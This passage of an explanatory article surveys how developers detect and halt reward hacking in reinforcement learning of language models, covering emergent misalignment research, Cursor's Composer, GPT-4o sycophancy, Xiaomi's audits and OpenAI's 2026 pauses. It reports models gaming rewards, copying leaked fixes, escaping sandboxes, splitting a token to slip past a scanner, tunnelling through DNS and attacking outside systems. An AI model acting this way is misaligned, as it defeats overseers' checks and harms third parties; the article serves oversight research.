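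Repairing the tests would not directly correct these side effects, because the updates depend on rewards for programming and blackmail never appears in those rollouts. The misaligned behaviour might fade along with the exploit, or it might remain after the coding results look normal. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide this kind of misalignment behind contextual triggers, where an ordinary evaluation could miss it. Restoring a checkpoint from before the hacking removes both the exploit and the misaligned behaviour without anyone having to find them.

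Asking a model what it thinks of reward hacking is a poor check for misalignment. Jose and Stastny first trained some models on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, hoping that hacking would then not affect the models' other behaviour. These models described hacking favourably and approved of their own exploits, even when challenged. Yet after reinforcement learning they were more misaligned than models that had not seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

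Telling the model in the training prompt that reward hacking was acceptable worked better. The policy still hacked, but its misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to hack. This could limit the damage when a developer can't repair a task quickly. But it may not work for every model, since Jose and Stastny note that another group found no measurable benefit.

The experiment didn't compare a rollback with a patch, and its tests rewarded only cheating, so side effects may be weaker in a run where most reward is earned honestly. Its results still make a rollback the safer default once hacking is common. If an alarm goes off when 2% of rollouts hack and the last clean checkpoint is 100 steps back, a patch without a rollback is easier to justify. The developer should then run the same tests, unrelated to the hack, on the current model and the earlier checkpoint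 and compare the results.

### Repair before restarting

A rollback makes the exploit rare again, but the exploit still earns the same reward. In Prime Intellect's story-writing test, some words that were rare at the start took over within a few dozen steps. By analogy, restoring a checkpoint with a low hacking rate and changing nothing else may not delay the hacking for much longer than that. Deng and colleagues found that the onset of hacking varies substantially between repeated runs, so it may come later or sooner after a restart than it did in the original run. By contrast, a fresh set of rollouts sometimes gets a run past a numerical failure.

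He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Lightning v1.0*, give a clear example of a repair. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to fix bugs that the makers of a dataset had inserted into real Python projects. AI agents that read the recorded rollouts and logs helped find cases in which the policy fetched the original source code instead of fixing the bug. It did this in four ways:

- It searched the project's Git history for the correct version.
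- It downloaded the source from GitHub with wget or curl.
- It used pip, Python's package installer, to download the package.
- It downloaded the code with a Python networking library such as urllib.

The last three exploits all depend on the policy's access to the internet. Blocking wget and curl would have left pip and urllib available, and the policy would probably have used them more. He and colleagues instead blocked all outgoing connections except to a list of approved services. They also disabled Git commands and hid the folder that holds the project's history. These two repairs covered all four exploits and any download tools the policy had not yet tried.

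The model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of programming tasks, rose from 41.8% to 56.4%. But the researchers don't report a hacking rate from before or after the repairs, so this result can't show how well the repairs worked. They also don't describe restarting a run. The repairs also leave the policy without practice using Git and the internet, which programmers use for honest work and which the policy may have in deployment. Removing only the correct version from the Git history would keep more of Git usable, but it would take more work and be easier to get wrong.

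Before restarting, the developer can test the repair by running the discarded model in the repaired environment, since that model is probably better at finding the loophole than any earlier checkpoint. If its reward falls to match its score on hidden tests, the known exploits no longer work. If the reward stays well above that score, the model has another exploit. The developer should also rescore the flagged rollouts from the failed run with the repaired scoring. These tests cover only what the old policy learned to do, and a restarted one may still find something new, so the monitors need to stay on. The developer also has to measure their baselines again, because a repaired task can change the normal reward and the number of false flags.

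### Stopping when the reward can't be repaired

Some flawed rewards have no loophole that a programmer can close. A judge that slightly favours flattery may be the best one available, and retraining it may only change the bias. The developer can abandon the run, or accept the reward and stop training before its errors outweigh its benefits. Miao and colleagues used a rise in MOP to choose the stopping point.

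*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule with a mathematical guarantee. The derivation starts from the policy's occupancy measure η, which Laidlaw and colleagues also used. η contains one frequency for each state-action pair, and the expected reward is the sum of each frequency multiplied by the reward for that pair. A reward function is therefore a direction in the space of these frequencies, and training moves η in that direction.

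The possible points form a shape with flat walls, because the frequencies have to be consistent with how the environment works. Training against a proxy then goes through the following stages:

1. In the interior, the policy moves straight in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90°, both rewards rise.
2. The policy reaches a wall and can no longer go straight, so it moves along the wall in whichever direction still raises the proxy most.
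3. That new direction may lead away from the true reward. If it does, the proxy keeps rising while the true reward falls.

Each new wall turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the proxy gains less and less for the same distance. The rule uses this slowdown. Suppose the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. Training should stop at the first step where

gain in proxy reward / distance moved < sin θ × size of the proxy reward

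where the distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two occupancy measures. (The size is the length of the proxy's reward vector, after removing any part that can't affect how policies rank.)

If the policy moves at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, the left side is cos φ times the proxy's size. Training therefore continues as long as φ is no more than 90° − θ. With θ at 30°, the limit is 60°. When φ is 50°, the least favourable true reward is 80° from the policy's direction and still rises slightly. When φ is 70°, it is 100° away and would fall, so training stops. But if the true reward lies on the side of the proxy nearer the policy's direction, only 40° away from it, stopping gives up a substantial gain.

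If θ is an upper limit, the true reward never falls before the stopping point. If the proxy's gain per unit of distance also declines steadily, no other point on the training path has a better worst case. If it doesn't, the rule still prevents a fall but may stop at a worse point. If the estimate of θ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as never stopping.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, where they could calculate the true reward. Optimising the proxy eventually reduced the true reward in 19.3% of the 30,400 combinations of world, reward and training pressure. The rule prevented all of these falls, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. The loss was smaller when θ was small. In the other 80.7% of combinations, stopping early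 could only lose reward because there was no fall to prevent.

The rule would be much harder to apply to a language model, because nobody can list how often the model writes every possible answer, and estimates from rollouts would be noisy. A developer could plot the gain in proxy reward against the distance from the reference policy and check the held-out score when the curve flattens, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

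θ is also hard to estimate. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using expert judgements of the true reward, which might work for a judge with a known bias. But if a loophole is undiscovered, the experts would be comparing answers on which the proxy and the true reward still agree. Their estimate of θ would be too small, and the rule would let training continue after the policy found the exploit.

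## What monitors caught and missed at AI developers

A stopping rule offers little protection against a loophole that nobody knows about, so it matters how developers find loopholes. Developers of large models have published little about this, and the accounts that exist often omit how long the failure lasted. Several of the best-known cases from 2026 were also security incidents, in which an agent reached systems it had no permission to use. Security incidents and reward errors need separate treatment because either can occur without the other.

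### Composer's broken tool calls and missing edits

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in programming agent called Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company trains this agent on its real users. One cycle takes about five hours:

1. The current checkpoint serves users, and the software collects billions of tokens from their sessions.
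2. The software turns the users' reactions into rewards.
3. An update changes the weights.
4. The new checkpoint runs through a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench.
5. If the tests show no significant regression, the new checkpoint replaces the old one.

Because the cycle is short, nearly all the rollouts come from the policy that Cursor is training, but a bad habit can also go through almost five updates in a day.

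Composer does much of its work through tool calls, which are instructions to read a file or run a command. At first, Cursor discarded every example with an invalid call. Because a discarded example never brought a negative reward, Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

A broken call can spread in this way without ever being rewarded. In an invented example, the policy always fails a task, making a valid call 90% of the time and a broken one 10% of the time. If each update halves the odds of a valid call relative to a broken one, the share of broken calls rises to 18%, 31%, 47% and 64% over four updates. The same mechanism makes screening risky when the software removes rollouts after computing the advantages. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. The account omits who noticed the broken calls and how.

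In the second failure, Composer could avoid the penalty for a bad edit by asking the user for clarification and writing no code, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. Cursor wants its agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward function meant that the incentive to ask never reversed. Without intervention, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Jackson and colleagues credit monitoring with catching the problem, and a change to the reward function stabilised the edit rate. They don't say how long the problem went undetected.

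The edit rate counts edits, but other measures of quality could have improved while Composer did less work. Suppose users make 100 requests. Composer answers 80 with safe edits, of which users keep 90%, and 20 with risky edits, of which they keep 40%. Overall, users keep 80% of the edits. If Composer asks questions instead of making the risky edits, that figure rises to 90%, although Composer makes a fifth fewer edits. For an earlier update, Cursor reports a 2.28% rise in edits that stay in the codebase. If Cursor computes that figure per edit, readers also need the number of edits to interpret it.

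Comparing each checkpoint only with the previous one can hide a slow decline, as a moving baseline does. If the edit rate fell by 2% per checkpoint, it would be 38% lower after 24 checkpoints, or five days, yet every test before release might still pass.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users but also harder to get away with, since people who are trying to get work done will object. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. The argument depends heavily on that condition, and OpenAI had already found that what users reward in the moment can differ from what serves them.

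### Two failures that people noticed first

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. According to the company's review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Combined with other changes, this reward weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

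The update passed OpenAI's offline tests and did well in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on release measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead. It completed the release on 25 April. Complaints followed almost at once. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April as a stopgap and began a rollback the next day.

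The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured approval, which the flawed reward had inflated. A held-out judge that shares the training judge's bias has the same weakness. The testers' unease was a better signal, but OpenAI had no metric to support it, and several metrics looked good.

The rollback was simple because GPT-4o's weights did not change after release. The three-day response was fast by the standards of most software, but a system like Composer's could make 14 further updates in that time, each trained on the previous version's behaviour.

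In 2026, OpenAI described a milder kind of drift in its models. A reward for an optional "nerdy" conversational style favoured metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. These metaphors spread to answers in other styles and persisted across several releases. People noticed them in ordinary conversations, and after that, counting the words was easy. OpenAI then removed the reward.

Nobody would have thought in advance to track how often a model mentioned goblins. A program could still find such a habit by comparing how often every word occurs in the answers of the current policy and the reference policy. If the share of answers containing a word rose from one in 10,000 to one in 100, a sample of 10,000 answers from each policy would include about one such answer from the reference policy and about 100 from the current one. That difference would stand out even in a comparison of 50,000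 words. Someone would have to read the list of words whose frequency had changed, most of which would be harmless.

### Xiaomi's audits

The fullest public description of audits during a training run is in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by Xiaomi's LLM-Core team on two mixture-of-experts models with 310 billion and 1.02 trillion parameters. Each training step used 1,568 prompts with 16 rollouts each, for a total of 25,088 rollouts. The LeetCode set-up needs 98 steps to produce that many, so in a run like MiMo's, even a one-step delay in an alarm can be serious.

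In early experiments, the policy often fixed bugs in open-source projects by finding the published fix. When the task was to repair a Windows problem in pytest, a testing tool, one rollout installed a newer version of pytest and read its source code. Others downloaded the corrected file from GitHub, copied a newer version of the whole project, or read the discussion of the original bug. He et al. found the same kinds of exploits in the Agent Lightning project.

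Xiaomi did most of its work against these exploits before the run began:

1. The team added training examples in which the model recognises the faulty reasoning behind such a shortcut, corrects it and carries on with the real task.
2. It removed build logs, caches and later Git commits from the tasks, and cut off the network.
3. A "hack agent" searched the cleaned tasks for remaining exploits. The team repaired what it found and ran it again, until it found no successful exploit in any task.

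The hack agent found many loopholes that the team had neither seen in training nor covered in its cleaning. Each round of repairs tended to expose more weaknesses. A list of loopholes drawn only from past rollouts would have been badly incomplete, at least for these tasks.

During the run, Xiaomi regularly audited stored rollouts and used the findings to repair the tasks further. A grader model also compared the rollouts within a group. If it found evidence that one depended on a leaked or outside answer, the software set that rollout's reward to zero before computing the advantages. The logged share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout for both models.

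Two per cent of a step is about 500 rollouts. How many more the detectors missed depends on their recall, which Xiaomi doesn't report. The true share could have been up to 2.1% if recall was 95%, or up to 11% if it was 18%. Monitors that read reasoning have had both detection rates in laboratory tests, though on very different exploits. Xiaomi's grader had more evidence than those monitors because it could inspect the code and run tests, so 18% is probably too pessimistic.

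The definition of a confirmed hack is also narrow. In separate audits, Xiaomi found that policies trained without the online grader increasingly hid errors, loosened validation checks and changed settings specifically for the evaluation. These tricks are also meant to raise the pass rate, but they don't use a leaked answer, so the rule for resetting rewards would not cover them. The grader instead ranked passing solutions by quality and shifted credit towards the better ones.

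Another gap was that the grader examined only groups containing both passes and failures. If all 16 rollouts for a prompt passed by using an exploit, the grader would never examine them. The audits of stored rollouts could still catch the exploit.

The grader's verdicts changed the reward, so the low share could also mean that the policy had learned to produce hacks that the grader didn't confirm. This is less likely here than elsewhere because of the hack agent's work before the run.

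### A numerical failure that the benchmarks missed

Xiaomi also caught a failure that had nothing to do with hacking. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called the router decides which experts handle each token. When the team let reinforcement learning change the router of the larger model, the load on the 384 experts in one layer became steadily less even:

| Measure | Start of the run | Step 20 | With the router frozen |
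|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the load (standard deviation / mean) | 0.78 | 2.0 | About 0.7 |
| Load on the busiest expert, relative to the mean | 6 times | 16 times | About 5.5 times |
| Experts with under a tenth of the mean load | 0.5% | 22% | About 1% |

To find the cause, the team took the checkpoint from step 20 and restored only the router to its values from before reinforcement learning. The load across the experts returned to nearly its original balance, and the benchmark scores did not change. The drift was therefore in the router, not the experts.

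This diagnostic rollback reverted only one component and preserved what the rest of the model had learned. Xiaomi then froze the router throughout its main training. The signal was clear well within 20 steps, although a developer who watched only benchmark scores could have missed it. The evidence comes from one layer and one pair of runs.

The team also handled changes in entropy without stopping training. It set separate clipping limits for tokens with positive and negative advantages, and adjusted them during the run. It widened the positive limits and narrowed the negative ones when entropy fell too low, and did the reverse when entropy rose too high. The interruptions that *MiMo-V2.6* records had more ordinary causes, such as faulty GPU memory. The larger run had to restart after step 14 because the grader had become unreachable over the network.

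### Reasoning that the graders should not have seen

Some failures leave no obvious trace in the rollouts. In several OpenAI training runs, the models that graded rollouts could read the policy's written reasoning. Baker and colleagues had shown that this is dangerous because a policy trained against a monitor of its reasoning can learn to leave out the incriminating parts.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, saw OpenAI's findings before publication and assessed them in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded models' chains of thought (CoT) when it built a system to detect such grading automatically and scanned its past training runs. By then it had released models trained this way, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, for which the affected grader had scored 1.5% of rollouts. Anthropic had made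 a similar mistake, which exposed the reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for three models (Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6).

These percentages measure exposure, not how often the reasoning changed a grader's score or whether any policy learned to hide something. OpenAI's main evidence that little harm followed was that access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that the score from *Monitoring Monitorability* stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the *Monitoring Monitorability* score unaffected, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

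Redwood Research mostly agreed, and its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining doubt is about small effects. Two graders that can't see the reasoning might disagree on 3% of rollouts because their prompts differ. That disagreement would make it impossible to detect a grader whose verdict changed in 1% of cases because it could see the reasoning. If the whole run covered ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guessed, 1% of 1.5% of it is still 1.5 billion tokens of training that penalise or reward what the reasoning contains.

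OpenAI ran further experiments that deliberately trained on reasoning, nearly always with more affected samples than any released model had received. The measured properties did not change substantially, and the reviewer found this convincing for those properties. But a rare statement, such as an occasional mention of a goal that the designers would find alarming, might disappear at a different rate. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the models had learned to suppress something of this kind.

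Monitoring behaviour would have been a poor way to detect this failure, because the fault was in the connection between the policy and its graders. A developer can test that connection before a run by putting a random string in the reasoning of a few test rollouts and checking that it never appears in a grader's input.

### Unexpected behaviour in internal use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on one problem for a very long time. During internal use, it showed behaviour that the company's tests had missed. The model was already trained, so there was no training to halt.

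In one evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, although the task's public instructions asked for a submission on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at this stage, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox (an isolated environment for running code), found one and posted the submission. In another case, a scanner blocked a message because it contained an access token. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and rebuilt it when the program ran, so the scanner never processed the whole token.

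A monitor that approves actions one at a time can miss this, because each step may look acceptable on its own. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can suspend a session. It also trained the model to remember its instructions over long rollouts.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, but it gives no counts. The test has the same limit as planted failures. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier actions, so some of the situations may not have tested the safeguards.

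### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

In August 2026, OpenAI published a rule for halting training in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The system works in stages:

1. Classifiers read the model's internal activations at every token that it writes.
2. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the actions, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.
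3. The system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of surfacing the activity. A likely breach of a critical security boundary gets the highest priority.
4. The alert pages the safety, security and research teams.
5. If those teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

Checking every token is possible only because later stages filter the flags. A training step at Xiaomi produced 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens, so a classifier that wrongly flagged one token in a million would produce around 3,000 false flags per step. However, the investigators never examine what the classifiers miss. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) later described the stages as four automated layers followed by a human response, and listed audits of internal traffic among its tests of the system.

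The rule requires developers to justify continuing training. That suits agents with access to real systems, but it would be excessive for a model that has only started to write longer answers.

Even when everything works, up to an hour can pass between the first sign of a problem and the pause in training. If each step takes 10 minutes, that allows up to six more updates.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, though this varies widely between workloads. The overhead is smaller as a share of a whole training run. In Xiaomi's larger run, generating rollouts took 43.8% of the compute, so the same overhead would have added about 9% to the total.

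The rule applies to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an OpenAI model. For Astra, a more capable model, it also covers all other tool use. OpenAI had previously focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run that used tools.

The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. A policy that hard-codes the answers to its own unit tests might do none of these things. The published rule therefore gives little indication of how OpenAI would respond to an ordinary reward hack, although the same post describes separate work on better reward models. The system also relies partly on the models' written reasoning. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged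 that models could learn to hide their intentions in this reasoning and said that the company had designed its training to make this less likely.

### What set off each pause

OpenAI announced several pauses between July and September 2026, with different triggers.

The first pause followed the security incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says its security team noticed the anomalous activity, and that Hugging Face's team had separately detected and stopped it on its side. OpenAI then paused research use of its most advanced models wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code and reviewed the remaining work case by case.

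The second pause was a response to Astra's capabilities rather than to any misbehaviour. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks might have reached the "Critical" level on the company's own scale of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

By 18 August, the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It gave both the July incident and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI insisted the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. The largest planned run stayed on hold as a precaution, not in response to an alarm, while smaller runs provided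 evidence about the model's behaviour.

The September pause is the only one of the four that began with a documented alarm during a training run. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) summarises OpenAI's report on the incident. An agent had to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues. Its search tool returned nothing useful, and it could not reach search engines directly. It then found that the environment's DNS resolver, which translates website names into network addresses, forwarded queries to the outside world. It used this channel to question a public chatbot.

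The monitor flagged the behaviour in under 15 minutes, and a person began to review it soon afterwards, but the automatic stop failed. Somebody cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours later, roughly two hours after the deadline the August rule would have set. A developer who tests only whether a monitor raises an alarm would miss this kind of fault, so a drill should continue until the updates have stopped.

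Reports disagree on when OpenAI paused training. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, while Diario TI and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) give 20 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which implies that it began on 20 September. NDTV's date is probably a typo for 20 September.

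The incident was a security breach, but it also resembles a reward hack, since asking a chatbot for the answer is similar to reading a published fix, as Xiaomi's policies did. It is not known whether the agent would have earned a reward for it. Monitors for forbidden network traffic and for leaked answers could both have flagged the same rollout, and a developer counting incidents would have to decide whether to record it as a security breach or a reward hack.

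Before the restart, OpenAI moved its frontier training to an environment without live internet access, where agents search a stored copy of web content. It also had teams of agents attack isolated copies of its infrastructure. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across tasks that should have been separate. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from the monitors, which does not rule out a more difficult route. It will not resume training the model involved in the September incident. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, found gaps in OpenAI's internal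 monitoring, which the company says it has closed.

Anthropic, too, paused some of its training environments in 2026, and it discussed loopholes in them in a post that August. None of the other accounts describes a developer halting a run because of a reward-hacking alarm. Cursor and Xiaomi changed the reward or the task while training continued, and OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o after its release.

### The cases side by side

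In the table, a dash means that the developer's account gives no answer.

| Case | Failure | Signal | Who or what noticed | Delay | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer, tool calls | Broken calls avoided negative rewards | – | – | – | Counted broken calls as failures |
| Composer, edits | Questions replaced risky edits | Falling edit rate | Cursor's monitoring | – | Changed the reward |
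| GPT-4o | Flattery and easy agreement | Complaints after release | Users and staff | About 3 days | Rolled back |
| Goblins | An odd habit spread between styles | Remarks in conversation, then word counts | Users and staff | Several releases | Removed the reward |
| MiMo-V2.6, leaked answers | Policy copied published fixes | Evidence in rollouts | Grader model and audits | – | Zero reward, repaired tasks |
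| MiMo-V2.6, router | Uneven load on experts | Load statistics | Xiaomi's team | Within 20 steps | Froze the router |
| Graded reasoning | Graders could read the reasoning | Scan of past runs | OpenAI's new detector | Until after release | Built automatic detection |
| Long-running model | Evaded sandbox and scanner | Behaviour in internal use | OpenAI | – | Paused access, added a monitor |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Agents attacked outside systems | Anomalous activity | Security teams at both companies | – | Paused some research use |
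| DNS channel, September 2026 | Agent reached an outside chatbot | Monitoring alert | Automated monitor | Under 15 minutes to flag, about 2.5 hours to stop | Cancelled the run, paused for 11 days |

The delays in the table measure different things. The GPT-4o delay is counted from release, because nobody has published the training step at which the flattery began. The delay for the September incident covers the behaviour of one agent in one run. Neither figure is a detection delay in training steps, and only the router case comes close to providing one.

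### Why these cases give no catch rate

The share of rows in which a monitor caught the failure is not a meaningful detection rate, mainly because the rows leave out failures that nobody noticed. Developers can estimate the number of unnoticed failures by sampling unflagged rollouts, but the audits described here don't include such an estimate.

Some later discoveries show that monitors missed cases. OpenAI found its graded reasoning only when it ran a new detector over old data. Since the July incident, it has been reviewing its models' past activity, and The Straits Times reports that it has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The number of those cases that a monitor had flagged at the time is not public.

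Developers also choose which failures to describe, so the catch rate among published cases can differ from the true one. Suppose a developer has 40 failures in a year, of which monitors catch 20, users notice 5 and nobody finds the other 15. The true catch rate is 50%. If the developer publishes four of the monitors' catches and all five failures that users noticed, an outsider counts four out of nine, or 44%. If it publishes 16 catches and one failure that users noticed, the outsider counts 94%. Which failures get published depends partly on where they happened, because failures inside a training run are easier to leave out than failures in released products.

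Regular reporting could reduce this problem. ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) describes six reports that OpenAI published in September 2026, with more to follow. Readers could estimate a rate from them only if OpenAI stated how many rollouts it had checked and how it chose the cases.

Developers count different things, so even complete reports would be hard to combine. Xiaomi's 2% is the share of rollouts with confirmed hacks. OpenAI's 1.5% and Anthropic's 8% are shares of rollouts or episodes in which a grader could have read the reasoning, whether or not anything went wrong. One incident can be a single agent's DNS queries or a habit that spread through millions of conversations.

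The scan for graded reasoning suggests a more useful figure. Each time a developer builds a new detector, the developer could run it over stored rollouts from earlier runs and report how many of the failures it finds had been flagged at the time. This would measure the old monitors' recall on failures that the new detector can recognise. It would probably overstate their overall recall, since the old and new detectors may miss the same exploits. The developer would also have to keep the rollouts, which at Xiaomi's scale means storing about three billion tokens for every training step.
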